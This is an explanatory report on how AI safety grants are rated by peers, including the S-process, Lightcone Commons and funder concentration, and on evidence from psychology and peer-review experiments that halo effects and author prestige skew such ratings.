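# How prestige, halo effects and deference shape ratings of AI safety work

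## Who rates AI safety work, and what do they have to go on?

AI safety is the research, policy work and advocacy that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Small non-profits do much of this work, funded largely by donations. Donors cannot see how much any group has reduced the risk, so they and their advisers ask people in the field for their opinions. A *peer rating* is a score, ranking or funding recommendation that someone gives to work or a group in their own field. Two schemes built on such ratings, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, together expected to direct about $110 million in 2026.

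### Why no rating ever gets marked

Researchers can judge a charity that hands out malaria nets by comparing child deaths in villages with and without the nets. To judge an AI safety group the same way, they would need to count catastrophes across many copies of the world, some with the group and some without. The outcome in our one world can't show whether the group helped, because a catastrophe may never come even if the group did nothing, and may come even if the group made it less likely.

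Donors can observe more immediate results, such as whether a group published what it promised, whether its findings replicate, or whether a law it backed passed. How much these results matter depends on where the danger from AI comes from, and people in the field disagree about that. Some think that certain kinds of safety research help people build dangerous systems faster, so it is unclear even whether that research does more good than harm.

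Unlike weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether it rained, people who rate AI safety groups never find out whether they were right. Poor raters are therefore hard to weed out, and good ones have no record of accuracy to show. Lightcone Commons, a platform that has matched funders with grant evaluators since July 2026, concedes on its site that there are "very few reliable proxies" for the quality of a grant, and even fewer that applicants cannot game. It tries to address this by recruiting evaluators with "strong reputations". But a reputation for picking good grants is also largely based on peers' ratings of earlier grants, whose effect on AI risk nobody has observed either.

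### The forms a rating takes

The most formal kind of rating is a recommendation that a funder give a specific sum. In a reference call, a grantmaker privately asks someone who knows the applicant what they think, so outsiders usually can't compare the answer with what the group later did. Endorsements are public, such as when a known researcher backs a group's fundraising appeal, or when a "regrantor" (someone who spends a donor's budget) funds a project on Manifund, a platform where proposals and grants are public. Donor guides cover dozens of non-profits and recommend which ones to fund.

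One person's judgement can reach donors by several of these routes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, has served four times as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and published guides for donors in 2024 and 2025. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists, for other donors, what the same twelve evaluators would have funded with more money. A donor who finds that the guide and the list agree may be counting Mowshowitz's opinion twice.

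### The S-process, step by step

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and in 2026 also for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It calls its evaluators "recommenders" and its method the "S-process", short for "simulation process".

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-process, an application usually needs a quick grant from a "speculator" before the recommenders see it. There are about 40 speculators, whom SFF describes as trusted individuals chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, and each has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants. A quick grant guarantees entry to the round, and over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one. A recommender can also admit an application directly, but this is rare. The first rating is therefore usually one speculator's decision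 to make a grant.

Twelve recommenders then review the applications. Six sit on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track for work against concentrations of authority, and three on a Fairness Track for work on how AI could empower the disempowered. They can also rate applications outside their own track. For each group they want to fund, recommenders enter a *marginal utility function*, a curve showing how much the next dollar is worth at every level of funding the group might already have.

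As an invented example of how the curves work, suppose a recommender values the first dollar to group Alpha at 10 points and the first dollar to group Beta at 6. The value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $200,000 for Alpha and $300,000 for Beta. If she had $220,000 to give, she would fund only Alpha until its next dollar was worth 6 points, which happens at $80,000. She would then fund both, keeping the next dollar to each equally valuable. Alpha would end up with $120,000 and Beta with $100,000, and the next dollar to either would be worth 4 points.

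The recommenders talk to one another during the round and adjust their curves. The funder also draws curves, which show how much the funder values deferring to each recommender and at what point someone else would make better use of the next dollar. The software then has the recommenders take turns, each giving to whichever remaining funding gap they value most. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the participants can simulate many such delegations before they decide, and in that round the funder could make final adjustments to the amounts.

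Because recommenders take turns allocating money instead of averaging their scores, a group with one keen supporter can do very well even if everyone else is lukewarm. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, received a recommendation of $1.607 million. The Freedom Track supplied $1.561 million of that, and the six Main Track recommenders supplied $46,000.

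SFF does include one averaged recommender, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves are the equally weighted average of everyone's. It allocated nothing to MIRI and $676,000 out of a total of $919,000 to FAR AI, a research non-profit. This is consistent with many recommenders thinking FAR AI fairly good and none putting it first. The synthetic recommender accounted for about a tenth of the money in 2025 and about a sixth in the main round of 2026.

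SFF asks recommenders for about 30 hours of work, and the 2026 round gave them more than 200 applications, an average of about nine minutes each. Recommenders must skim every application but need to evaluate only some of them closely, and some recommenders work several times the requested hours. Even so, a recommender who has already heard of the people behind an application has a large head start in evaluating it.

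### How two newer schemes differ

Lightcone Commons grew out of the same software. Its evaluators rank projects in a "funding order", the sequence in which they would spend money if they were the only funder. Funders can rank both projects and evaluators in the same way. When two parties want to fund the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would give up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

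Evaluators may ignore any application outside their expertise, recommend groups that never applied, and skip the discussions. No one can veto a grant. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so they benefit financially from being trusted. The platform had made its first-round funding decisions by mid-November 2026 and expected to grant about $45 million in that round.

Habryka (2026), the platform's founder, estimates in its launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, how much time a funder needs for each way of taking part. Choosing grants directly takes about 50 hours. Working out which evaluators to trust takes about 10, and bringing an evaluator the funder already trusts takes two or three. By these estimates, deferring to an evaluator takes at most a fifth of the time needed to assess the work directly.

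The smaller grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, ran a single round funded by $1 million from one donor, Anton Makiievskyi. The round drew 581 applications and closed in July 2026. Screening removed 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received money, about $30,000 each on average. An endorsement is a much less detailed rating than an SFF curve, though the grants were also much smaller.

### A small field with few funders

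The best public overview of AI safety funding is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers thirteen funders as of 1 November. Many of its figures are estimates.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Staff on AI safety grants (full-time equivalent) | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 75 | no |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 3 | no |
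| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 18 | no |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 11 | no |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | 12 | no |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | 10 | yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | 2 | yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | 1 | no |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | 2 | no |
| BlueDot Impact | $11 million | 1 | yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | about $10 million | 2 | yes |
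| Manifund | $8 million | 2 | yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million | 1 | yes |

The rows add up to about $1.85 billion and 140 staff, with some double counting where one funder's money passes through another. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of both. The six funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million, or 8% of the total. Coefficient runs open calls for particular kinds of project but finds most of its grants through its own research, and Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals. To be considered for most of the money, a group therefore has to get a funder's attention, and a recommendation from someone the funder already trusts is an obvious way to do that.

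Several rows also share the same donors. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of Coefficient's money. He also put $29 million into SFF's 2026 main round, alongside Tallinn's $34 million, and both men fund Lightcone Commons. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, guesses that both men's wealth is heavily invested in AI.

SFF's 2026 main round recommended 115 grants to 114 organisations, but SFF used only twelve recommenders, two of them anonymous. Lightcone Commons had confirmed only fifteen evaluators by November.

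The published lists overlap. Two of Lightcone's fifteen evaluators, Mowshowitz and MIRI's president Nate Soares, were SFF recommenders in 2025. A third, the blogger Scott Alexander, appears in the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Two more hold posts at other funds. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund, and Caleb Parikh advises it and manages the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. At least five of the fifteen have therefore rated for more than one funder. This count leaves out SFF's anonymous recommenders and every round before 2024.

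Some raters also run groups that other raters assess. At least three of the fifteen lead or co-founded an organisation that SFF recommended for funding in 2025: Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky at MIRI, and Oliver Habryka at Lightcone Infrastructure, for which SFF recommended $1.3 million. Lightcone Infrastructure runs both Lightcone Commons and the forum LessWrong, where much of the field holds its debates.

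Two of SFF's nine named recommenders in 2025, Soares and Malo Bourgon, came from MIRI, where Bourgon is chief executive. Both sat on the Main Track, and nearly all of MIRI's SFF money came from the Freedom Track, so the figures don't suggest that they voted funds to their own organisation. In 2026 SFF began consulting a panel of nine outside organisations about contested grants, without giving them a vote. Manifund names four of the nine, and three of those (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) had received SFF recommendations the year before.

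Some overlap between raters and the people they rate is unavoidable, and some is useful, because the people who know most about AI safety work are mostly the people who do it. The obvious worry is self-dealing, which funders can guard against by having raters with a conflict of interest step aside. Shared mistakes are harder to guard against, and raters who read the same forum and have often worked with one another will make them.

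### A simple model of a rating

It helps to split a rating into parts:

*rating = true quality + shared error + private error*

True quality is what the donor wants to know, which here is the reduction in risk that a grant would buy, expressed on the raters' scale. Private error is specific to one rater's judgment of one group. For example, she may have misread the budget, or the founder may have reminded her of someone. Shared error is error that raters have in common, for example because they all heard the same admiring story about the founder.

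Suppose a group's true quality is 5 out of 10, but its founder's fame adds 2 points to everyone's rating. Three raters with private errors of +1, −1 and 0 give it 8, 6 and 7, for an average of 7. Asking thirty more people who have heard of the founder would make the average more precise, but it would still be about 7. Adding raters tends to cancel their private errors but not the error they share, so twenty ratings may be worth far fewer than twenty independent opinions.

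Errors that raters share distort a ranking when they favour some groups over others. An error that raised every group's score by 2 points would leave the ranking unchanged, but fame favours only the groups whose founders have it. A donor can't detect a shared error from the ratings alone, because ten raters might agree that work is good after judging it themselves or after hearing that it is. To tell which, someone has to observe the work's true quality, which nobody can do in AI safety, or change what the raters know about the author while keeping the work the same.

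Raters also influence one another, so the field distinguishes between two kinds of opinion. A rater's *independent impression* is what she concludes from the evidence she examined, and her *all-things-considered view* also takes account of what others think. Suppose she reads an application and thinks it deserves a 4, then learns that three colleagues she respects each gave it an 8, and settles on 6. The 6 may well be better for her own decision, but a donor collecting opinions would do better with the 4. The four ratings average 7 with her independent impression and 7.5 with her all-things-considered view, because the 6 partly counts her colleagues' opinions a second time.

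Recommenders in the S-process revise their curves after talking to each other, so the sums that SFF publishes reflect their all-things-considered views. Some of this revision surely makes the ratings more accurate, for example when a recommender learns that a group has lost its lead researcher. But she may also revise out of *deference*, which means moving her judgement towards someone else's because of who they are, without checking their reasons. The published sums do not show how much of the revision came from new information and how much from deference.

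Three things besides the work itself might influence AI safety raters. The first is the founder's reputation. It can act through a *halo effect*, in which a general impression of a person or group shifts the scores a rater gives on separate criteria. It can also produce a *reputation premium*, the part of a rating that comes from knowing who did the work rather than from the work itself. The second is a tie to a *frontier lab*, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. People in the field use such ties as credentials. When Habryka listed the evaluators he hoped to recruit, he introduced two by their past work at OpenAI and one by his post at Google DeepMind. The third is the stated view of a few leading figures, some of whom, like Yudkowsky and Soares, are evaluators themselves.

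Following any of these isn't necessarily a mistake. A founder may have earned their reputation with good work, and a lab may have hired well, so ratings that follow the name also track quality to some degree. The error raters share is the part of the name's effect on their ratings that doesn't reflect quality.

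## How does a general impression of a group affect scores on separate criteria?

A donor who doesn't trust a single overall rating can ask for a scorecard with separate scores for, say, a group's leadership, research and openness. The halo effect removes much of the benefit of separate scores, because a rater who admires a group may be too generous on every criterion at once. Without that effect, the scores could better show where the group is strong or weak, and a score that is too generous on one criterion might be partly offset by one that is too harsh on another.

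### The cadets and the lecturer

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. His data included army officers' ratings of aviation cadets. Ratings of physique had a *correlation* of 0.31 with ratings of intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (they always rise and fall together). Thorndike thought these correlations were too high for traits so weakly related. He concluded that raters are "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities" and to score each quality independently.

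Thorndike had no separate measure of how fit or clever the cadets were, so he couldn't rule out that the fitter ones really were a little cleverer. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, argued that correlations of this kind can't show that the halo effect exists. Pleasant people may be better looking on average. A rater's taste in personality may also happen to line up with their taste in looks. A football player might like hearty manners and a brawny build, while a drama student likes wit and a lean build. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each rater's scores for personality and looks will match, even though neither score has influenced the other.

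Nisbett and Wilson therefore ran an experiment that changed the general impression but kept the traits the same. They showed 118 psychology students at the University of Michigan a seven-minute interview with a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with a strong accent. Half the students saw him play a warm teacher, who said he enjoyed class discussion. The other half saw him play a cold one, who said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. On an eight-point scale of liking, the warm version scored 5.48 and the cold version 3.18.

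The students also rated three of the lecturer's traits on a scale from extremely appealing to extremely irritating. Most who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found the same two traits irritating. About half the warm group liked his accent, while the great majority of the cold group found it irritating.

To check whether he had simply smiled more when playing the warm teacher, Nisbett and Wilson showed the videos without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both. What he said must therefore have caused the original difference. The silent videos can't rule out that he softened his accent in the warm role, so the evidence of a halo effect is weaker for the accent than for looks and mannerisms.

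Nisbett and Wilson then asked some of the students whether liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their ratings of his traits. Most said it had made no difference, and most stuck to that when the researchers pressed them, some heatedly. Other students were asked whether his traits had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. They had cause and effect mostly backwards, though an accent can be grating in its own right.

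Asking grant evaluators about halo effects may not reveal them. An evaluator can sincerely report that a founder's charm had no effect on her score for the group's research plan and still be wrong. For the same reason, Nisbett and Wilson thought that rules on blind review and conflicts of interest should not rely on even the most honest people's assurances that they can judge independently.

Nisbett and Wilson distinguish two forms of the halo effect. In the strong form, a general impression changes people's judgments of things they can observe perfectly well, as when the students judged the lecturer's looks and accent. In the weaker form, people guess at what they don't know from what they do. Both forms can affect the same scorecard, because raters of AI safety groups can observe some of what they have to score but often not all of it. Someone with nine minutes to spend on an application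 has very little evidence about, say, how well the group's managers handle disagreement. If she has to give a score for management anyway, her general impression is the easiest thing to base it on.

### Separating halo from real correlation

Researchers can estimate part of the halo effect from ordinary ratings if at least two people have rated the same subjects. This is useful because they can't create a warm and a cold version of every employee or charity.

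Suppose two supervisors, Ann and Ben, rate the same hundred workers on punctuality and quality of work. The correlation between Ann's punctuality scores and her quality scores is a *within-rater* correlation. It includes any real tendency for punctual workers to do good work, plus Ann's habit of scoring workers she likes higher on both. The correlation between Ann's punctuality scores and Ben's quality scores is an *across-rater* correlation. It leaves out the effect of Ann's habit, because her liking a worker can't raise Ben's scores.

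The across-rater correlation needs adjusting before it can be compared with the within-rater correlation, because Ann and Ben also disagree for ordinary reasons, such as having watched different shifts. Say their scores correlate at 0.5 when both rate the same criterion, and Ann's punctuality scores correlate at 0.3 with Ben's quality scores. Dividing 0.3 by 0.5 gives 0.6, an estimate of how strongly the two criteria would correlate without that disagreement. If the within-rater correlation is 0.8 after a similar correction for each rater's own inconsistency, halo has inflated it by a third.

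*Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?* (Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones, 2005) analysed 90 years of research on job ratings. It found that halo inflated the correlations between one rater's scores on different criteria by 33% when supervisors did the rating and by 63% when colleagues did. Two criteria with a real correlation of 0.6 would then correlate at about 0.8 in supervisors' ratings and 0.98 in colleagues' ratings. At 0.98, the second score adds almost no information to the first. The figure for colleagues is more worrying for AI safety, where the raters are mostly peers, though office workers rating a colleague are a loose comparison for researchers rating an organisation.

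The same analysis also shows that a high correlation doesn't prove halo. After removing halo and three other kinds of measurement error, Viswesvaran and colleagues still found a general factor, an element common to all the criteria, that accounted for 60% of the variance (the spread in scores). People who are good at one part of a job really do tend to be good at the others. Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, suggest that cognitive ability and conscientiousness could cause this. They also warn against treating the criteria as redundant, since a manager choosing a training course needs to know what a worker is bad at. Organisations could easily have a general factor of their own, because money, competent managers and good hiring help with almost everything.

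The 60% describes ratings after the researchers have removed the errors. In *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) put the person rated at only 20% to 30% of the variance in raw ratings. Much of the rest comes from the raters, some of whom are stricter than others or get on better with certain workers.

Even that 20% to 30% isn't all performance, because it would include any bias that all the supervisors share, as Foster and colleagues point out. Such a bias would also make the supervisors agree more with one another. Comparing correlations within and across raters therefore detects only the halo that is specific to each rater. If Ann and Ben have both heard that a worker is brilliant, Ann will rate his punctuality higher and Ben will rate his work higher, and the comparison will treat the resulting correlation as real. This limitation is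 serious in a field where raters hear the same stories about the same founders.

### Halo in ratings of companies

Halo effects also occur when people judge groups. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) describes experiments in which Barry Staw told some groups that they had done well at a task and others that they had done badly, although all had done about equally well. Members of the "successful" groups remembered more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change than members of the "unsuccessful" ones. They were describing groups they had worked in, so first-hand knowledge of a group does not always prevent a halo effect.

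Rosenzweig argues that qualities like culture and leadership are vague, so people infer them from something more concrete, usually financial results in business. When the network equipment maker Cisco was growing fast in the late 1990s, observers praised its strategy, its handling of acquisitions and its attention to customers. After the technology bubble burst, they criticised all three, although in Rosenzweig's view the company had changed very little.

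Researchers have looked for the same pattern in the business magazine *Fortune*'s list of "most admired companies". Executives, directors and financial analysts score large companies in their own industry on criteria such as innovation, product quality and the quality of management. *Removing the Financial Performance Halo From Fortunes Most Admired Companies* (Brown and Perry, 1994) found that earlier financial results heavily influenced the ratings, explaining 55% of the variance in companies' overall scores in the 1991 survey.

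Some of that link is legitimate, because a few of the survey's criteria are themselves financial, such as a company's value as a long-term investment, and a company with good products will tend to earn more. Brown and Perry proposed removing the financial halo before using the ratings for research, essentially by predicting each company's rating from its finances and keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted ratings. If a company's predicted rating is 7.0 and its actual rating is 7.6, its adjusted rating is +0.6. But this also removes any real quality that helped produce the profits, so the adjusted rating may be too low for companies that earned their success.

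Flanagan, O'Shaughnessy and Palmer repeated the analysis with more recent surveys in *Re-Assessing the Relationship between the Fortune Reputation Data and Financial Performance* (2011) and found a far weaker link between finances and overall ratings. They concluded that the list contains a good deal of information about reputation that financial data don't. The 55% figure therefore describes one year's survey and can't be assumed to hold for others.

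But a general impression can come from something other than profits, so a weaker link with profits doesn't mean that raters have started to score each criterion separately. Collins observes in the course notes *Assessing business performance* that Apple came first for many years on all nine of the survey's criteria, from social responsibility to people management. Collins finds it hard to believe that no company in the world was better than Apple at any of them, and suggests that people asked nine questions give their general impression nine times.

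### An example from AI safety

Public scorecards that rate AI safety non-profits on separate criteria are hard to find, but a prominent one rates AI companies. For the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six domains. They used evidence that the institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, had collected on 37 indicators. The experts gave each company one letter grade per domain and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged the grades.

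Two of the domains seem quite different. Existential safety covers how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from future AI systems, including its research on controlling them. Information sharing covers how open it is about its products, risks and safety practices. The table converts the published letter grades to numbers on the institute's scale, where a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

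| Company | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ (1.3) | B+ (3.3) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.3) | B− (2.7) |
| Google DeepMind | D (1.0) | B− (2.7) |
| Meta | F (0) | D+ (1.3) |
| Z.ai | F (0) | D (1.0) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F (0) | D (1.0) |
| xAI | F (0) | D (1.0) |
| DeepSeek | F (0) | D− (0.7) |
| Mistral | F (0) | D− (0.7) |

The average is 0.4 for existential safety and 1.6 for information sharing. Multiplying each company's differences from the two averages together and adding up the products gives 4.74. The squared differences add up to 2.94 for existential safety and 8.10 for information sharing, so the correlation is 4.74 / √(2.94 × 8.10), or 0.97.

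This is the highest of the 15 correlations between pairs of domains, but most of the others are also high. They average about 0.85, and the lowest is 0.60. With every domain on the same scale, a single number for each company, chosen to best fit all six domains, would account for about 88% of the variation in the grades.

The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because it comes almost entirely from the gap between three companies and the other six. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are well ahead in both domains, and the other six all have an F in existential safety. Whether a company is one of those three accounts for 98% of the variance in the first column and 94% in the second. The letters also hide some detail. Mistral's six letters average 0.12 on this scale, but its published overall score is 0.33, so at least one of its Fs must stand for an average above zero.

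A halo effect could produce numbers like these. Reviewers knew which company they were grading, and a reviewer who thinks of Anthropic as the responsible one may grade it generously on every criterion. But there are at least two other good explanations. One is that the companies really differ this much. A company that employs many safety researchers can do more research on extreme risks and document its models in more detail.

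The domains also overlap. The indicators for existential safety include whether a company has published a credible strategy and whether it publishes relevant research, both of which partly measure openness. The institute concedes that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice because it relies mainly on public information. A secretive company can lose marks twice for withholding the same information, even if every reviewer is fair.

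A company's grades could differ widely across the six domains. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. Correlation doesn't capture this difference, because it measures only whether the same companies come out ahead in both domains. The reviewers may have graded existential safety much more strictly while still letting a general impression decide who came first.

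Scores for current harms correlate least with those for the other domains, at about 0.72 on average, compared with 0.92 among the remaining five. Four of the nine indicators for current harms are scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how AI models behave. Reviewers described Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results as stronger than expected and gave the company a C− for current harms and an F for existential safety. Benchmark scores may leave less room for a general impression to affect the grade. Alternatively, how a model behaves today may have less to do with the other five domains, in which case the lower correlation would not be evidence for or against a halo effect.

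The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell from the published averages whether a reviewer's general impression of a company affected its grades in separate domains. Suppose two reviewers grade a company, and it averages 3 in each of two domains. One reviewer might have given it 4 in both and the other 2 in both, which would suggest that each had a single opinion of the company. Or one might have given it 4 and 2 and the other 2 and 4, which would suggest that both saw a difference between the domains.

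With each reviewer's grades, an analyst could repeat the comparison of Ann and Ben. It would be evidence of private halo if a reviewer's grades for existential safety correlated much more strongly with her own grades for information sharing than with other reviewers'. If the two correlations were equally strong, private halo would be an unlikely explanation, though a halo shared by all the reviewers would still be possible. The estimate would be rough with only nine companies, and it would also depend on how many reviewers graded both domains, since not every reviewer graded every domain.

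Raters of AI safety non-profits may be more or less prone to halo effects than the index's reviewers. They usually have less public evidence and are more likely to know the staff personally, which could strengthen the effect. But non-profits are less famous than OpenAI, so many raters will start with no strong impression of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's ratings can't show which is true, because its recommenders enter one funding curve for each group. Any halo effect is included in that curve and can't be detected by comparing separate scores.

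A scorecard at least makes the comparison possible, but averaging its scores doesn't remove the halo effect. If a rater's admiration for a group raises every score, adding criteria can't cancel it, just as adding raters can't cancel an error they all share. A donor could easily mistake six high scores for six separate reasons to give, when they all reflect the rater's one favourable opinion of the group.

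## How much does a well-known name raise a rating?

A reputation premium is easiest to measure when reviewers rate the same work under different names, or when only some of them see the name. Researchers call hiding the name *blinding*. The best experiments use academic papers, because an editor can send one paper to hundreds of reviewers without telling them that others are reading a different version.

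### A Nobel laureate and a novice

Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. By then Smith's work had been cited about 54,000 times and Inoua's 42 times. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment using this paper, run by a team that included Smith and Inoua. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some versions carried only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name. Smith and Inoua hadn't yet posted or presented the paper anywhere, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

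The cleanest comparison covers the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author. A name can't have influenced their decision to take part, because any who saw one saw it only on the paper.

| Name on the paper | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Reviewers who saw the name of Smith, the laureate, were 26 percentage points less likely to recommend rejection than those who saw no name, while reviewers who saw the name of Inoua, the novice, were 17 points more likely to do so.

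Reviewers also answered six separate questions about the paper, and Smith's name raised the ratings on all of them. About 20% of those who saw Inoua's name agreed that the data supported the conclusions, compared with about 35% of those who saw no name and about 60% of those who saw Smith's, although the data were the same. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect. They doubt that reviewers were doing Smith a favour, since few are likely to have known him and he would not learn who they were. Widely cited reviewers showed about the same effect as everyone else.

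The name also affected who was willing to review. Of the researchers who answered the invitation, 39% accepted when it named Smith, 31% when it named nobody and 29% when it named the novice, Inoua. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they accepted were gentler than those who found out afterwards. Among those who knew beforehand, Inoua's penalty was too small to distinguish from chance.

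The experiment's main weakness is that it used one paper and one extremely famous economist. With 313 reviewers, it shows fairly precisely how much the names affected that paper's ratings, but not how much the effect would vary from paper to paper.

### Famous authors, universities and companies

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment covering 500 papers at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. The researchers randomly chose half the reviewers to see the authors' names and employers, and hid these from the other half. Nearly every paper went to two reviewers from each half.

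Tomkins and colleagues used the blind reviewers' scores to estimate each paper's quality, then tested whether reviewers who saw the names favoured certain papers more than those scores would predict. They counted an author as famous if the author had at least three earlier papers at the conference and 100 publications overall. They counted Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! and Facebook as the top companies.

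| Paper has an author who is | Share of papers | Odds multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| famous | 16% | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 |
| at a top-50 university | 27% | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| at a top company | 18% | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 |

The odds of a favourable review are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one. In this model, a paper of average quality with no prestigious author had about a 14% chance of a favourable review from someone who could see the names. Multiplying its odds by 2.10 raises that chance to about 25%. The top-company label had the same effect as raising the blind score by 0.92 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a paper's typical distance from the average).

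The company estimate is the most relevant of the three to frontier labs, since two of the four companies, Google and Facebook (now Meta), train leading AI models today. It is also the largest, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the true effects could be equal.

Average scores hardly differed between the two halves, so the names didn't make reviewers more generous overall. The names raised scores for papers with prestigious authors and lowered them for the rest.

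Seeing names also influenced which papers reviewers asked to read. Reviewers at this conference "bid" for papers after seeing the titles and, optionally, the abstracts. Those who could see names bid for about 20 papers on average, compared with 25 for those who couldn't, and were slightly more likely to choose papers from top companies and universities.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that the statistical test behind these figures can find a premium where none exists. This can happen because two blind reviewers measure quality poorly. Their scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.38. If papers from top companies are better on average, and one gets the same middling blind score as an ordinary paper, the company paper is more likely to have had unlucky reviews. Two more reviewers would then tend to prefer it even if they ignored the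 names, and the test would count that preference as an effect of the company's prestige.

In some of Stelmakh and colleagues' simulations, which contained no bias, the test reported bias at least half the time, when it should have done so at most 5% of the time. Letting reviewers see the names when they bid adds to the problem, because the two halves may end up with different kinds of reviewer for the same paper. Stelmakh and colleagues don't claim that there is no premium, but some of the 2.10 may reflect real quality that the blind scores missed. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem by using a single paper.

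### Before and after ICLR hid the names

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the main conferences in machine learning, the field closest to technical AI safety research. It publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Reviewers could see authors' names in 2017 but not from 2018 on. Sun, Barry Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, studied 5,027 papers from 2017 to 2020 and measured prestige by how often other researchers had cited the authors.

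If the names had been helping prestigious authors, the link between prestige and scores should have weakened in 2018. A test for a steady weakening across the whole range found no evidence of this (p = 0.68). If there were no real effect, a result at least this strong would still occur 68% of the time.

Sun and colleagues then divided each year's papers into thirds by prestige. Scores fell for the top third (p = 0.0035) and didn't detectably change for the other two. Trying a second analysis after the first has failed makes a chance finding more likely, but 0.0035 is low enough to remain significant after a correction for three comparisons. As a check, they compared 2018 with 2019, two years in which reviewers saw no names, and found no change in any third.

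The lower scores had no detectable effect on which papers were accepted. About half the papers counted as accepted in those years, and Sun and colleagues think most of the prestigious ones were good enough to lose some points and still be accepted.

Reviewers disagreed with each other more when they couldn't see the names. A name gives every reviewer the same hint, which may be right or wrong. So a donor should expect five raters to agree somewhat about a famous founder's group, even if they read the work differently.

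ICLR also changed its rating scale in 2020, cutting it from ten grades to four. Before that, a ten-percentile drop in prestige was associated with a fall of about 3 percentage points in the chance of acceptance. Afterwards, the fall was about 1.8 points. A coarser scale gives reviewers fewer ways to rate a favoured author slightly higher. Neither change was a randomised experiment, though, and authors may have changed what they submitted at the same time.

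### Papers with and without an early preprint

Even when a conference hides authors' names, reviewers may find them online. ICLR lets authors post a *preprint*, a public version of the paper with their names on it, before reviewing begins. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used preprints to compare over 18,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They called a paper "open" if its preprint appeared before reviewing began, and "blind" if none appeared before the decisions came out. They also placed each author's institution on a ten-tier prestige scale, which covers companies as well as universities and has labs such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the top tier.

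A *slope* here is the difference in rating, on ICLR's 0-to-10 scale, associated with one step up in prestige. If reviewers reward names they can discover, the slope should be steeper for open papers.

| Whose institution counts | Blind slope | Open slope | Difference from bottom to top tier | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.06 points | 0.306 |
| Most prestigious author | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.14 points | 0.041 |
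| Average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.19 points | 0.008 |

The extra advantage for open papers is therefore about 0.06 to 0.19 points over the full range of prestige. The first-author difference could easily be due to chance. Of the other two differences, only the one based on the average of all authors would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for running three tests.

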